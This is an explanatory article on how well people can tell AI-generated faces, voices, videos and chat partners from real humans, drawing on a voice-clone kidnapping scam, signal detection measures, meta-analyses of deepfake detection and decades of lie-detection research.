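# Can people tell AI impersonations from real humans?

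## What is being judged, and how accuracy is measured

AI programs can produce faces, voices, videos and written conversation that many people mistake for those of real humans. To test how well people can tell the difference, psychologists and computer scientists show volunteers a mixture of real and synthetic items, or let them chat with a person and a machine, and count the mistakes. The results matter outside the laboratory because people who answer the phone often have only their own hearing to rely on. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, note that most detection software examines finished recordings, not calls in progress.

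On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man said he had her daughter Sarah, and then a crying, panicked voice came on and apologized to her. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her statement to the US Senate's committee on aging, Del Mastro (2026) writes, "IT WAS HER VOICE". The man threatened her and kept her on the line for five and a half hours, while she and her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico. She heard the voice again about four hours into the call. Sarah had been at work all day. It is still unproven that a program made the voice, and an accomplice crying on the phone could perhaps have had the same effect. Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) described the use of AI only as "suspected". The police were still investigating in October, when Arshad (2026) retold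 the story in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*.

### Three questions in one phone call

Del Mastro had to judge whether the crying voice was human, whether it was Sarah's, and whether a drug cartel had really taken Sarah. She judged the second by ear and based her answers to the other two on it.

These questions can have different answers. An impressionist is human but is not the person he claims to be. A genuine recording of Sarah in tears would have been both human and hers, but the kidnapping would still have been a lie. The man making the demands was, as far as anyone knows, a human lying in his own voice. People switch from one question to another without noticing. In 2024, as Arshad recounts, a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected that a request for money was a phishing attempt. He stopped doubting that the request was honest after joining a video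 call where he recognised the faces and voices of colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, and he paid out about $25.6 million.

Experiments that put the questions separately get different answers. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers and ran two studies. In one, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both; nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. Given a real voice and its clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different speakers who sounded alike. In the other study 300 listeners heard single clips and had to say whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 60.8% of the AI voices and 67.4% of the real ones. A clone can evidently be good enough to pass as a particular speaker and still sound a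 little off to someone who is listening for a machine. (These were strangers' voices, heard in short clips, so the study cannot say how a mother would do.)

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, suggest why recognising somebody differs from spotting synthetic media. Recognition depends on a stable memory built up over many encounters, while spotting synthetic media probably depends more on noticing irregularities, including artefacts, the visible or audible flaws left by the generating program.

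### How the fakes are made

Face generators learn from large collections of photographs. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the older type, one program generates faces and a second classifies images as generated or real. The two train against each other until the second can no longer tell the difference well. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step to produce a picture. Both can produce the face of someone who does not exist. Video impersonation more often begins with real footage. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of 40 studies, describes face swaps, which put one person's face in place of another's, and lip-syncing, which fits the mouth movements to new audio.

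Synthetic speech is made either by a program that reads typed text aloud or by voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another person's voice. In voice conversion a person does the talking and only the sound is synthetic, so "is this a human?" has no clear answer. A voice clone imitates a particular person, while other synthetic voices have no human original. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds. Cloning takes little material or skill. Barrington and colleagues gave a commercial service two recorded prompts per speaker, and Arshad cites a Consumer Reports test in which four of six products let researchers easily clone a voice from public audio after only ticking a box to say they had the right to do so. A chat persona takes even less, since it needs only a persona prompt, a set of instructions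 to a language model about what kind of person to imitate and how that person writes.

### Why research on lying comes into it

Long before AI-generated faces existed, psychologists were studying whether people can tell when a speaker is lying. That work addresses the third question, but the judge's position is much the same in all three. Each item is one of two kinds, and the judge has only appearance and behaviour to go on. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection alongside medical diagnosis and jury verdicts as tasks to which signal detection theory applies. Researchers on synthetic media have also borrowed theory from the study of lying. Truth-default theory holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, and Ivory and colleagues use it to explain why their volunteers tended to call faces and voices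 real, a tendency known as truth bias.

The comparison with lie detection is weakest for cues, the observable features that a judge uses or could use to decide. Liars give themselves away through such things as fear or the effort of keeping a story straight, whereas a synthetic voice's flaws come from the software and may be gone in the next version. Even if liars show few dependable signs, clones may show more, though a sign that works on this year's clones may not work on next year's. Findings about truth bias probably carry over better, because they are about the judge.

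Somoray and colleagues found several experiments that measured deepfake detection by asking whether a politician had really said the words in the clip. This confuses detection with knowledge of the news, because a viewer who follows the news can often answer without noticing anything about the picture.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose a screener examines 100 fakes and 100 real items, and flags 70 of the fakes and 35 of the real items as fake. Her hit rate, the share of fakes she flags, is 70%, and her false-alarm rate, the share of real items she flags, is 35%. She judges 70 fakes and 65 real items correctly, so her overall accuracy is 135 out of 200, or 67.5%.

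These percentages mix two things: how different the fakes look to her, and how suspicious she has to be before she says "fake". Signal detection theory separates them. In the account given by Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, every item leaves an impression of some strength, in this case an impression of fakeness. Fakes leave stronger impressions on average, but both kinds vary, so that their two bell curves overlap. The screener picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Her sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, convert each rate into a z-score (the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left) and subtract:

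d' = z(0.70) − z(0.35) = 0.52 + 0.39 = 0.91

The plus sign appears because z(0.35) is negative. A judge with a d' of zero cannot tell fakes from real items at all, and one who correctly identifies about 84% of each kind has a d' of 2.

The screener's response bias, meaning the answer she leans towards when unsure, is calculated from the same two z-scores. Stanislaw and Todorov average them and reverse the sign, which gives −0.07, a very slight leaning towards "fake". A positive value would mean a leaning towards "real".

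The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.70 / 0.35 = 2. When she says "fake", the odds that the item is fake double, though they can still be low if few items are fake. When she says "real", those odds fall to a little under half their previous value (0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46).

| Invented judge | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Right overall, half fakes | d' | Likelihood ratio |
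|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screener | 70% | 35% | 67.5% | 0.91 | 2 |
| The screener with a stricter threshold | 45% | 15% | 65% | 0.91 | 3 |
| A judge who flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| A trusting judge | 30% | 20% | 55% | 0.32 | 1.5 |

A judge who labels every item fake would score 100% in a study that showed her only fakes, even though her answers give no information about which items are fake. If the study included an equal number of real items, she would get all of those wrong and score 50%, the same as someone tossing a coin. Wixted says that testing with only one kind of item is still a surprisingly common mistake.

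Percent correct can mislead even when a study includes both kinds. Wixted gives the example of two people taking a memory test for faces. One gets 84% right and the other 74%, yet both have a d' of 2. The second scores lower because of a readiness to say "yes", which produces 98% hits but 50% false alarms. Wixted also objects to using the likelihood ratio, which he calls the diagnosticity ratio, as a measure of ability. The table supports his objection, because the screener's ratio rises from 2 to 3 when she becomes stricter, even though she is no better at telling the two kinds apart. The ratio is still the right measure for deciding how far to believe a particular verdict.

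Studies also differ in whether they treat real or fake items as the signal. Ivory and colleagues treat "real" as the signal, so a hit in their paper is a real face called real. Counting fakes as the signal does not change d' but flips the sign of the bias. On that count, their 172 volunteers flagged about 57% of the synthetic faces and 26% of the real ones. The average d' was 0.85, so the invented screener is fairly realistic. For cloned voices, the volunteers' hit rate was only 51% and their false-alarm rate was 44%, with a d' of 0.20.

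### One item or two

The screener judges items one at a time. Other experiments show a fake and a real item together and ask which is which. This is easier for the same judge, who needs no threshold and only has to pick the more suspicious of the two. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formula for expected accuracy on such pairs as Φ(d'/√2), where Φ turns a z-score back into a proportion. A d' of 0.91 gives 74%, compared with the screener's 67.5% on single items. In one experiment in the review by Somoray and colleagues, the gap was similar, with participants correct 75.43% of the time when items were side by side and 69.92% when they were shown one at a time. Someone who receives a suspicious phone call has no genuine one to compare it with, so the single-item figures are the closer guide to accuracy in that situation.

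Whether judges know they might be seeing a fake also matters. In the studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, when researchers showed people manipulated videos without warning them and counted only those who raised a suspicion themselves, detection rates ranged from 0% to 83.5%.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 to see whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. The test exists in both formats. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then judged whether that partner was human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it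 was given a persona prompt. Without one, they picked it 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

A 73% success rate for the machine means that the judges were right 27% of the time. Judges who noticed no difference between the two partners would be right about half the time, even if they always picked the left-hand chat. To score well below 50% over many conversations, judges must be picking up a real difference and misreading it, taking the machine's manner for the human one. Reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. Their d' was about −0.87, nearly as far below zero as the screener's was above it. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that negative scores can also come from chance variation in a small sample or from people pressing the wrong button. Chance is unlikely here because the preference for GPT-4.5 over the real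 person was statistically significant, and button errors would have to be very common to produce this result.

Low accuracy on fakes alone in a single-item test does not support that conclusion. The trusting judge in the table misses 70% of fakes because she strongly favours the answer "real", but she still flags fakes more often than real items, so she can partly tell them apart. In the one-partner test, Jones and colleagues found that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, so they correctly identified it as an AI only 46% of the time. But they judged actual humans to be human more than 54% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

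## The main views, and the pooled evidence they dispute

Researchers who study synthetic media disagree about how much people can still tell by looking and listening. Some also think this is the wrong thing to worry about.

### Four positions

Governments, police and journalists ask Hany Farid, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, to check whether photographs and recordings are genuine. In June 2026 he told the New York Times, "I feel like I'm going blind." He had begun to fail his own tests, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's profile. Three weeks later he said he did not trust his own eyes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

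Farid expects the average person online to be unable to tell real from fake within about two years, based on a trend in his experiments. He tells volunteers that half the items are fake and gives them examples beforehand. In NOVA's interview *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, he puts their accuracy at roughly chance for photographs, about 65% for voices and a little higher for video, and says that "all of those trends are going towards chance". He had also just struggled with a clone of his own voice, which a commercial service built from about three minutes of his speech. He had prepared three clips of himself talking, one of them the clone, and when he played them in the car he was not sure which was which. The interviewer, Hakeem Oluseyi, a former voice actor, picked out the clone on first hearing, but this proves little because he had a one-in-three chance of guessing it. Farid then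 explained that he had worked it out himself from the background noise, not the voice, because one clip had more reverb than another.

He still trusts his slower forensic work, but he told a class at Berkeley that each investigation takes time, while the average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds. He also has a commercial stake, since his company GetReal offers software that checks video calls, as he says in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. But Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), who declare no competing interests, come to the same view in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, concluding that human perception is "no longer a viable bulwark" against synthetic media. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) goes further and suggests that the cues in AI portraits may be "effectively absent for most users", although its volunteers scored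 slightly above chance.

Amy Dawel, who led a study at the Australian National University's Emotions and Faces Lab, thinks people have been looking for the wrong things. She agrees with Farid up to a point, saying that teaching people to look for a sixth finger or an odd earring has had limited success, partly because the programs have improved. But AI faces also "tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive", she says in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), and untrained viewers take those qualities as signs of a real person. If she is right, viewers already see the difference but misread it, much like the judges who took GPT-4.5 for the human, and they should improve once they are told that these qualities suggest an AI face. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated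 faces*, based their training on such overall impressions, and it worked on volunteers in Australia and again in Canada. In September a British team announced its own training programme, whose effect lasted at least 20 days, in University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). Dawel's team has so far tested only faces from StyleGAN, a family of GANs, and she says they still need to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators.

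Dawel also wants to keep humans involved in detection, because detection programs cannot explain their decisions and have shown serious weaknesses in recent benchmarks. *Is this real?* only partly supports her view. It found that people did better than the software on deepfake videos but worse on still images, which Dawel trains people to judge.

Timothy Levine, the communication researcher who proposed truth-default theory, holds that people usually catch a liar because his story doesn't fit what they know, or because they question him and check the answers, and seldom because of how he looks or sounds. Levine developed this view from research on human liars, but it is easy to apply to synthetic media. The Hong Kong finance worker was right to doubt the request, but the familiar faces and voices misled him. Farid describes an attorney working with him on a sensitive case who got a call about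 it from Farid's number, in Farid's voice. At some point the attorney grew suspicious and called Farid back to ask whether it had been him, and the two then agreed on a code word. Farid and his wife have one too, and he advises families who get a terrifying call to hang up and call back. In practice, his approach is similar to Levine's. But context can also help an impostor like the attorney's caller, who had the right number and knew about the case.

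Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong, of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, worry more about genuine recordings that nobody believes. The main threat, according to Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, may be "the erosion of trust in genuine audio". If listeners routinely doubt real recordings, those recordings lose their value as evidence in courts and newsrooms even where nobody has made a fake. Their listeners caught about as many fakes in 2026 as others had in 2021, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong put this down to scepticism. That is probably only half of it, because listeners who had merely become more suspicious would have caught more fakes as well. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.)

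### What 56 papers add up to

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, a weighted average across studies. They found 56 papers with 86,155 participants and took 137 effects from them. An effect here is one estimate of how well a group did, expressed as percent correct, as an odds ratio or as d'. The percentages came out as follows:

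| Medium | Effects pooled | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23 to 83.18 |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12 to 64.64 |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42 to 65.88 |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80 to 66.57 |
| All media | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87 to 62.10 |

The interval shows which averages remain plausible given the data. All five intervals include 50%, so Diel and colleagues write that people were not significantly above chance. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gave the same numbers but described performance as "consistently at chance level", which is a different claim. "Not significantly above chance" means that the data do not rule out 50%. For audio, the best single estimate is 62%, and the data do not rule out 80% either. To show that people are at chance, researchers would need a narrow interval around 50%, such as 49% to 51%, and the table has none.

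The overall interval only just includes 50%. Its width implies a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so if the true average were exactly 50%, a result at least this far from it would occur about one time in ten, which falls short of the usual one-in-twenty standard for significance. This is weak evidence that people are slightly better than chance, and it is not evidence that they are no better. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments on still faces, with 13,197 participants, got an average of 56.1%, and concluded that people perform above chance. The two reviews' averages are only about half a point apart, although their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

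Diel and colleagues also pooled 62 odds ratios. The average was 0.64, which they convert to an accuracy of 39% (0.64 / 1.64), with an interval entirely below chance. This is lower than the 55% accuracy figure probably because the odds ratios reflect performance on fakes, which suffers when people lean towards answering "real". Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy on real faces than on fake ones, which is consistent with such a leaning. In that case the 39% largely measures truth bias and does not show that people systematically take fakes for real and real humans for fakes. The pooled d' values, which measure discrimination separately from bias, did not differ significantly from zero.

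The intervals are wide despite the 86,155 participants, and most of the width must come from differences between the studies, which used different fakes, tasks and volunteers. If each participant had made a single judgement, and all the items had been equally hard, the overall interval would extend about a third of a percentage point either side of the average. It extends more than six and a half points, as one would expect from about 220 judgements. Not every participant contributed to the percentages, but that cannot account for so large a gap. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, 17 cast doubt on whether people could beat chance, while the other 13 reported accuracies from 54% to 78%. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites an experiment in which 50,444 people correctly identified 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of real ones, a d' of about 1.35. An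 average over such different tests depends heavily on which fakes the researchers chose, so it is a poor guide to how anyone will do on a new test.

Dawel could also cite Diel and colleagues' finding that accuracy averaged 65.14% when researchers tried to improve detection, with an interval from 55.21% to 74.46%, all above chance. But that average combines 15 effects from training, advice from software, and caricature, which exaggerates a fake's distortions to make them easier to see. It therefore can't show how much people learned to do unaided.

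The fakes are also old. Diel and colleagues last searched for papers in October 2024, and the generators used in those papers are older still. Generators have since improved, so the averages may well overstate how well people can spot current fakes. That is not certain, though, because volunteers in *Sure Enough to Share?*, published in November 2026, classified 62% of videos correctly, compared with the 57% that Diel and colleagues found for video. Their d' was 0.66, and they showed almost no leaning towards either answer. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because many of the older video experiments used face swaps on real footage.

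### One experiment across images, audio and video

A single large experiment avoids some of the problems with pooled averages, because everyone does the same kind of task. Cooke and colleagues recruited 1,276 North Americans, matched to the US population by age and sex, and collected 124,187 judgements of 194 items. They designed the survey to feel like a social media feed and reminded participants to scroll at their usual browsing speed. Participants got no feedback and weren't told what proportion of the items was fake. The audio and video clips lasted five or six seconds.

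Overall accuracy was 51.2%, with 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. Participants judged 38.8% of the synthetic items and 35.4% of the real ones to be synthetic, which gives a d' of about 0.09 and a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

This is close to chance, and the difficulty is the reverse of the one with Diel and colleagues' average. With so many judgements, even the difference between 51.2% and 50% could be statistically significant and still have no practical use. The estimate is precise only for these 194 items, and another set might have been easier or harder.

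People were less accurate on images of human faces (46.6%) than on landscapes (54.7%). For video, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 55.9% when the same clips came with sound. Older participants did worse, especially on anything with audio. Participants who called themselves highly familiar with deepfakes scored 51.9%, not significantly different from the 51.1% scored by those who had never heard of them or knew little about them.

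The way the researchers chose their items suggests that some of the fakes had noticeable flaws, despite the coin-toss result. They made some of the fakes themselves and collected others that people had already published, checking the source material of the collected ones for observable artefacts to confirm that they were synthetic. So at least some of the fakes came from material with visible or audible flaws, and people scrolling at normal speed either missed them or didn't recognise them as signs of a fake. All the synthetic items dated from before 2023, and the synthetic faces came from GANs, so newer fakes may have fewer flaws.

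Cooke and colleagues also left out most of what Levine would tell people to use. Participants had no captions, no comments and no way to look anything up. In the published version, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, the researchers acknowledge that this limits how far the findings generalise, and suggest that they apply best where people see little context or do not think critically about what they see. They recommend teaching people to cross-check and fact-check, which fits Levine's view.

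### The points in dispute

The most basic disagreement is about whether fakes contain cues that people could use to detect them. Low scores alone cannot settle this. People may score badly because the fakes have no flaws, because they miss the flaws, or because they mistake the flaws for signs of a real human. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring how fakes differ from real items, then testing whether viewers who know about the difference do better.

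A training course that shows people mostly fakes may just teach them to say "fake" more often. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on such a course, which used 50 AI images and only seven real ones. The analysts' d' rose by 0.36, while their response bias moved by a small and non-significant 0.12 towards "fake". They evidently got better at telling AI images from real ones. As in the meta-analysis, though, a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect.

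It is also unclear how far any of these results apply to live encounters. Earlier experiments mostly used fixed items and asked people outright to evaluate them, as *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out. Someone answering a phone call usually isn't warned that the caller may be fake. They can ask the caller questions, which volunteers couldn't do with a five-second clip, but they may have to think of them while the caller is threatening a family member.

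The last question is how accurate a judge must be to be useful as a safeguard. Farid says that the hardest part of building a detection system is keeping false alarms low, because people ignore one that keeps going off, "like car alarms on the street". Someone who judged phone calls as Cooke and colleagues' participants judged their feed, and hung up whenever she thought a caller was fake, would hang up on about one genuine caller in three. That might be tolerable if she then rang back, but not if she refused to help a son who really had been in an accident. Müller and Choong expect this kind of mistake to become more common.

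## What lie-detection research found about behavioural cues

Psychologists have long argued over whether a liar's face or voice reveals the lie. They too have found that people do only a little better than chance, and they have enough data to investigate whether this is because liars show few signs or because people rely on the wrong ones.

### Why a lie might show

In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued that liars have to hide both the feelings they are lying about and their guilt, anxiety or shame at lying, and that some of this leaks out. They expected the legs and feet to leak most and the face least. People react to one another's faces but seldom to their feet, so they have more reason to control their faces and more practice at it. Courses that teach people to read fleeting facial expressions are also based on the idea of leakage.

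Other theories don't depend on guilt. Lying may be stressful, and stress can raise the pitch of the voice and widen the pupils. Lying may also be hard work. Liars have to invent a story, remember it, keep it consistent with what the listener knows and watch for signs of suspicion, so they might hesitate, make slips and offer few details.

The psychologist Bella DePaulo doubted that lying would produce strong behavioural cues. Most lies are small, and people tell them every day without much shame. Honest speakers also want to be believed, and can look as tense as liars when they are nervous. In her view, liars differ from honest people mainly in knowing less about what they describe and being less emotionally invested in it, which would produce only weak cues.

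### 158 possible signs

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) pooled 1,338 estimates of how 158 behaviours differ between liars and truth-tellers. Most of the behaviours had little or no detectable link with lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming, seemed tenser and told less compelling stories. They were also less likely to include ordinary imperfections in their stories, such as admitting they had forgotten something.

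Many of the behaviours people expect from liars had no consistent link with lying, including fidgeting, blushing, stumbling over words and looking away. Yet looking away was the most frequently mentioned sign in 51 of the 58 countries where researchers surveyed beliefs about lying, according to *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011). Liars' pitch and pupil size did differ slightly from those of truth-tellers, in the direction that the stress theory predicts.

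For the median cue, the average liar and the average truth-teller differed by only about 0.10 standard deviations. This measure, d, is the same kind of distance as d', but taken on the behaviour itself. Someone who sorted speakers by that cue alone, using the best possible cut-off, would be right about 52% of the time. The number of details in a story is more informative. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, call it the best of the frequently studied verbal cues, with truth-tellers scoring 0.55 standard deviations higher. Someone who sorted speakers by this cue would be right about 61% of the time if they could count the details, but practitioners have told Vrij and his co-authors that they can't do so during an interview.

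Cues to lying were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially if their self-image was at stake and not just money. They were also more pronounced when speakers lied about something they had done wrong.

### How often people catch a lie

If behavioural cues to lying are weak, people should be poor at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) collected every experiment they could find in which adults judged both lies and truths told by strangers, in real time and without training or equipment. They found 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people judged 16 messages, each from a different speaker and lasting just under a minute.

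On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 47% of lies (their hit rate) and 61% of truths, so their false-alarm rate was 39%. The average d' was 0.24, close to the 0.20 that Ivory's volunteers scored with cloned voices. The likelihood ratio was about 1.2, so a verdict of "liar" should raise the odds that someone is lying by only about a fifth.

The results were consistent across experiments. Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extreme results came from experiments with few judgements, where chance has the most effect. In an experiment with more than 10,000 judgements, average accuracy was 54.3%. In experiments where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that experiments differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths.

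Judges were more accurate when they could hear the speaker. Accuracy was 50.5% for silent video, 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for video with sound. Judges also did better with a written transcript than with silent video. When they could see only the speaker's face, they did no better than chance, as Ekman and Friesen expected. But they did no better when they could see only the body, although that result comes from just nine groups of judges.

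Bond and DePaulo still describe people's ability to tell lies from truths as "nontrivial", based on another d of about 0.40. This d is the difference between how often judges believed truths and how often they believed lies, divided by a standard deviation that mostly reflects how much judges differ from one another. It ranks at roughly the 60th percentile among effects for 474 topics in social psychology.

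A d of 0.40 is consistent with 54% accuracy. People believed about 61% of truths and 52% of lies. That nine-point gap is small for someone deciding whether to believe a caller, but it is larger relative to the spread in judges' scores, which a d of 0.40 implies was only about 22 points. Part of that spread is luck, because a judge who hears eight lies and eight truths will have a noisy score. A longer test would reduce the noise and raise d without making anyone better at catching lies. The d of 0.40 is good evidence that people have some ability to detect lies, but the d' of 0.24 is a better measure of how useful that ability is.

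### Professionals and supposed wizards

A few people could be very good at detecting lies even if the average person is not. Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan reported finding some, whom they called wizards. But high scores also occur by luck. Suppose that 41 people each judge 16 messages, as in the typical experiment, and that each has a true accuracy of 54%. The chance that at least one of them will get 13 or more right (81% or better) is about 60%. Researchers who test many groups and keep the top scorers will therefore find apparent wizards even if none exist. They can show that the skill is real only if the same people do well again on new material.

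Bond and DePaulo's *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), a meta-analysis of 247 samples, found that judges' ability to detect lies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point after correcting for luck. The best scores were no higher than chance would produce. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people. These results don't rule out a few gifted individuals, but they suggest that there were few, if any, in the samples tested.

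Experience doesn't seem to help either. In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, assessed the same messages as people without that experience. The professionals did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, which is well within chance. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in a separate meta-analysis, also found no advantage for police and other professionals. Across all the studies Bond and DePaulo collected, professionals believed 52% of messages, compared with 56% for everyone else. Lack of feedback may be part of the problem, since an officer who wrongly believes or disbelieves someone may never find out.

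### Wrong cues or weak cues

People say that liars look away, but liars mostly don't. Judges may fail because they watch for the wrong cues, or because there are hardly any good ones. Teaching them the right cues should help in the first case, but not much in the second. Hartwig and Bond set out to decide between these explanations.

They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study judgements made from uncertain signs. A doctor who diagnoses an illness from symptoms can go wrong because the symptoms are a poor guide to the illness, because she applies her own rules inconsistently, or because she gives weight to the wrong symptoms. The model puts a number on each of these. In the case of lying, researchers first measure how well a statistical formula can predict from the speakers' behaviour who is lying. They then measure how well a second formula can predict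 from the same behaviour whom the judges will call a liar. Finally they ask how closely the two formulas agree. All the numbers are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. If the errors of the two formulas are unrelated, the judges' accuracy is the product of the three:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × agreement

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

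The agreement is almost perfect, so judges seem to give the cues roughly the right relative weight. The first number is the lowest because behaviour reveals little about lying. The corresponding figure averages 0.80 in lens-model studies of other kinds of judgement. Judges who weighted the cues ideally and used them with perfect consistency would raise accuracy from 0.21 to 0.36. With no improvement in the judges, accuracy would reach 0.47 if lying were as predictable from behaviour as the things people judge in those other studies. Hartwig and Bond conclude that weak cues are the main obstacle.

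They also compared the cues one by one. This is how some of them relate to what judges think and to whether the speaker is really lying:

| Behaviour or impression | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying | Speakers behind the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 | 90 |
| Story is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 | 395 |
| Voice sounds direct | −0.44 | −0.30 | 373 |
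| Has a pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 | 635 |
| Seems indifferent | 0.42 | 0.45 | 100 |
| Gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 | 883 |
| Looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 | 411 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 | 1,491 |
| Talks at length | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1,812 |

Across 57 cues, the more strongly judges associated a cue with lying, the stronger its link with actual lying tended to be (a correlation of 0.59). In 25 groups of speakers for which researchers had measured both associations, the correlation was 0.72. Eye contact influenced judges less than most of the cues did, despite what people say in surveys. People apparently judge by whether a story is coherent, but give the stereotype about eye contact when asked how they judge.

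People usually erred by giving a cue too much weight. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with verdicts but only 0.09 with lying. The cues' links to verdicts and to lying generally agreed, but some exceptions matter for anyone judging a face on a screen. People trusted speakers with pleasant faces far more than the evidence justifies, and they trusted competent-seeming speakers even more, although the figure for how competence relates to actual lying comes from only 90 speakers.

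The figure of 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated the agreement instead of measuring it directly. They divided 0.21 by the product of the other two numbers, which came from different sets of studies. If the errors of the two formulas are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, the agreement falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The 0.21 also doesn't quite suit the calculation, because Bond and DePaulo derived it from the d of about 0.40, which depends on how much judges vary, while the formulas are about how speakers vary. Judges may therefore misuse the cues more than 0.93 suggests. The case that cues are weak does not depend on the 0.93, because the 0.36 was measured separately and limits even an ideal judge.

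Hartwig and Bond found that attempts to train people to detect lies had produced little or no improvement. In one experiment they cite, training in made-up cues helped slightly, as did training in real ones, so part of the benefit may have come from making people pay more attention. There would be much more room for training to help with AI faces if Dawel is right that viewers see a difference but misread it.

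### High stakes and combinations of cues

Much of this research is about students telling unimportant lies in a laboratory. Someone who will go to prison if nobody believes him may give away far more, and there is some support for this in the finding that cues are more pronounced when speakers are motivated. When experimenters varied the speakers' motivation within a study, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths for the motivated speakers, by 0.17 standard deviations. The advantage disappeared in comparisons between studies.

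One reason may be that people who badly want to be believed look dishonest even when they are telling the truth. Viewers of silent video believed 54% of unmotivated speakers but only 47% of motivated ones. High stakes can therefore lead people to disbelieve more truthful speakers as well as more liars. Researchers have also looked beyond trivial lies. Bond and DePaulo point out that studies have covered murderers' lies and lies that could harm children, and say that accuracy for high-stakes lies is also within a few points of 50%. The evidence about the most serious lies is weaker, because it is often hard to establish who was lying outside the laboratory.

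The lens model already accounts for another objection, that a combination of weak signs might give a liar away. A slight pause means little alone, but it may mean more alongside a higher voice and a thin story. The 0.36 correlation comes from 59 analyses that predicted lying from between 2 and 38 cues at once, and those with more cues did no better on average. Results varied a good deal. The middle half of the correlations ran from 0.24 to 0.65, so some combinations worked fairly well on some groups of speakers. In a later meta-analysis of combined cues, Hartwig and Bond (2014) put the best achievable accuracy at about 70%.

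The 70% is well above 54%, which supports the view that behaviour contains information judges miss. But researchers reached 70% by measuring each behaviour and then applying statistical formulas. A listener has to notice the same behaviours while following the conversation, without being told beforehand how much weight to give them.

### Whether the cues are real

Publication bias may partly explain even the weak cues. Suppose that liars and truth-tellers differ by 0.10 standard deviations on some behaviour, and that a researcher compares 20 of each. The result will be statistically significant only if the measured difference is about 0.64 or more. If journals favour significant results, the published studies will overstate the difference more than sixfold. Averaging them in a meta-analysis does not remove the error, because the studies that found nothing are missing from the average.

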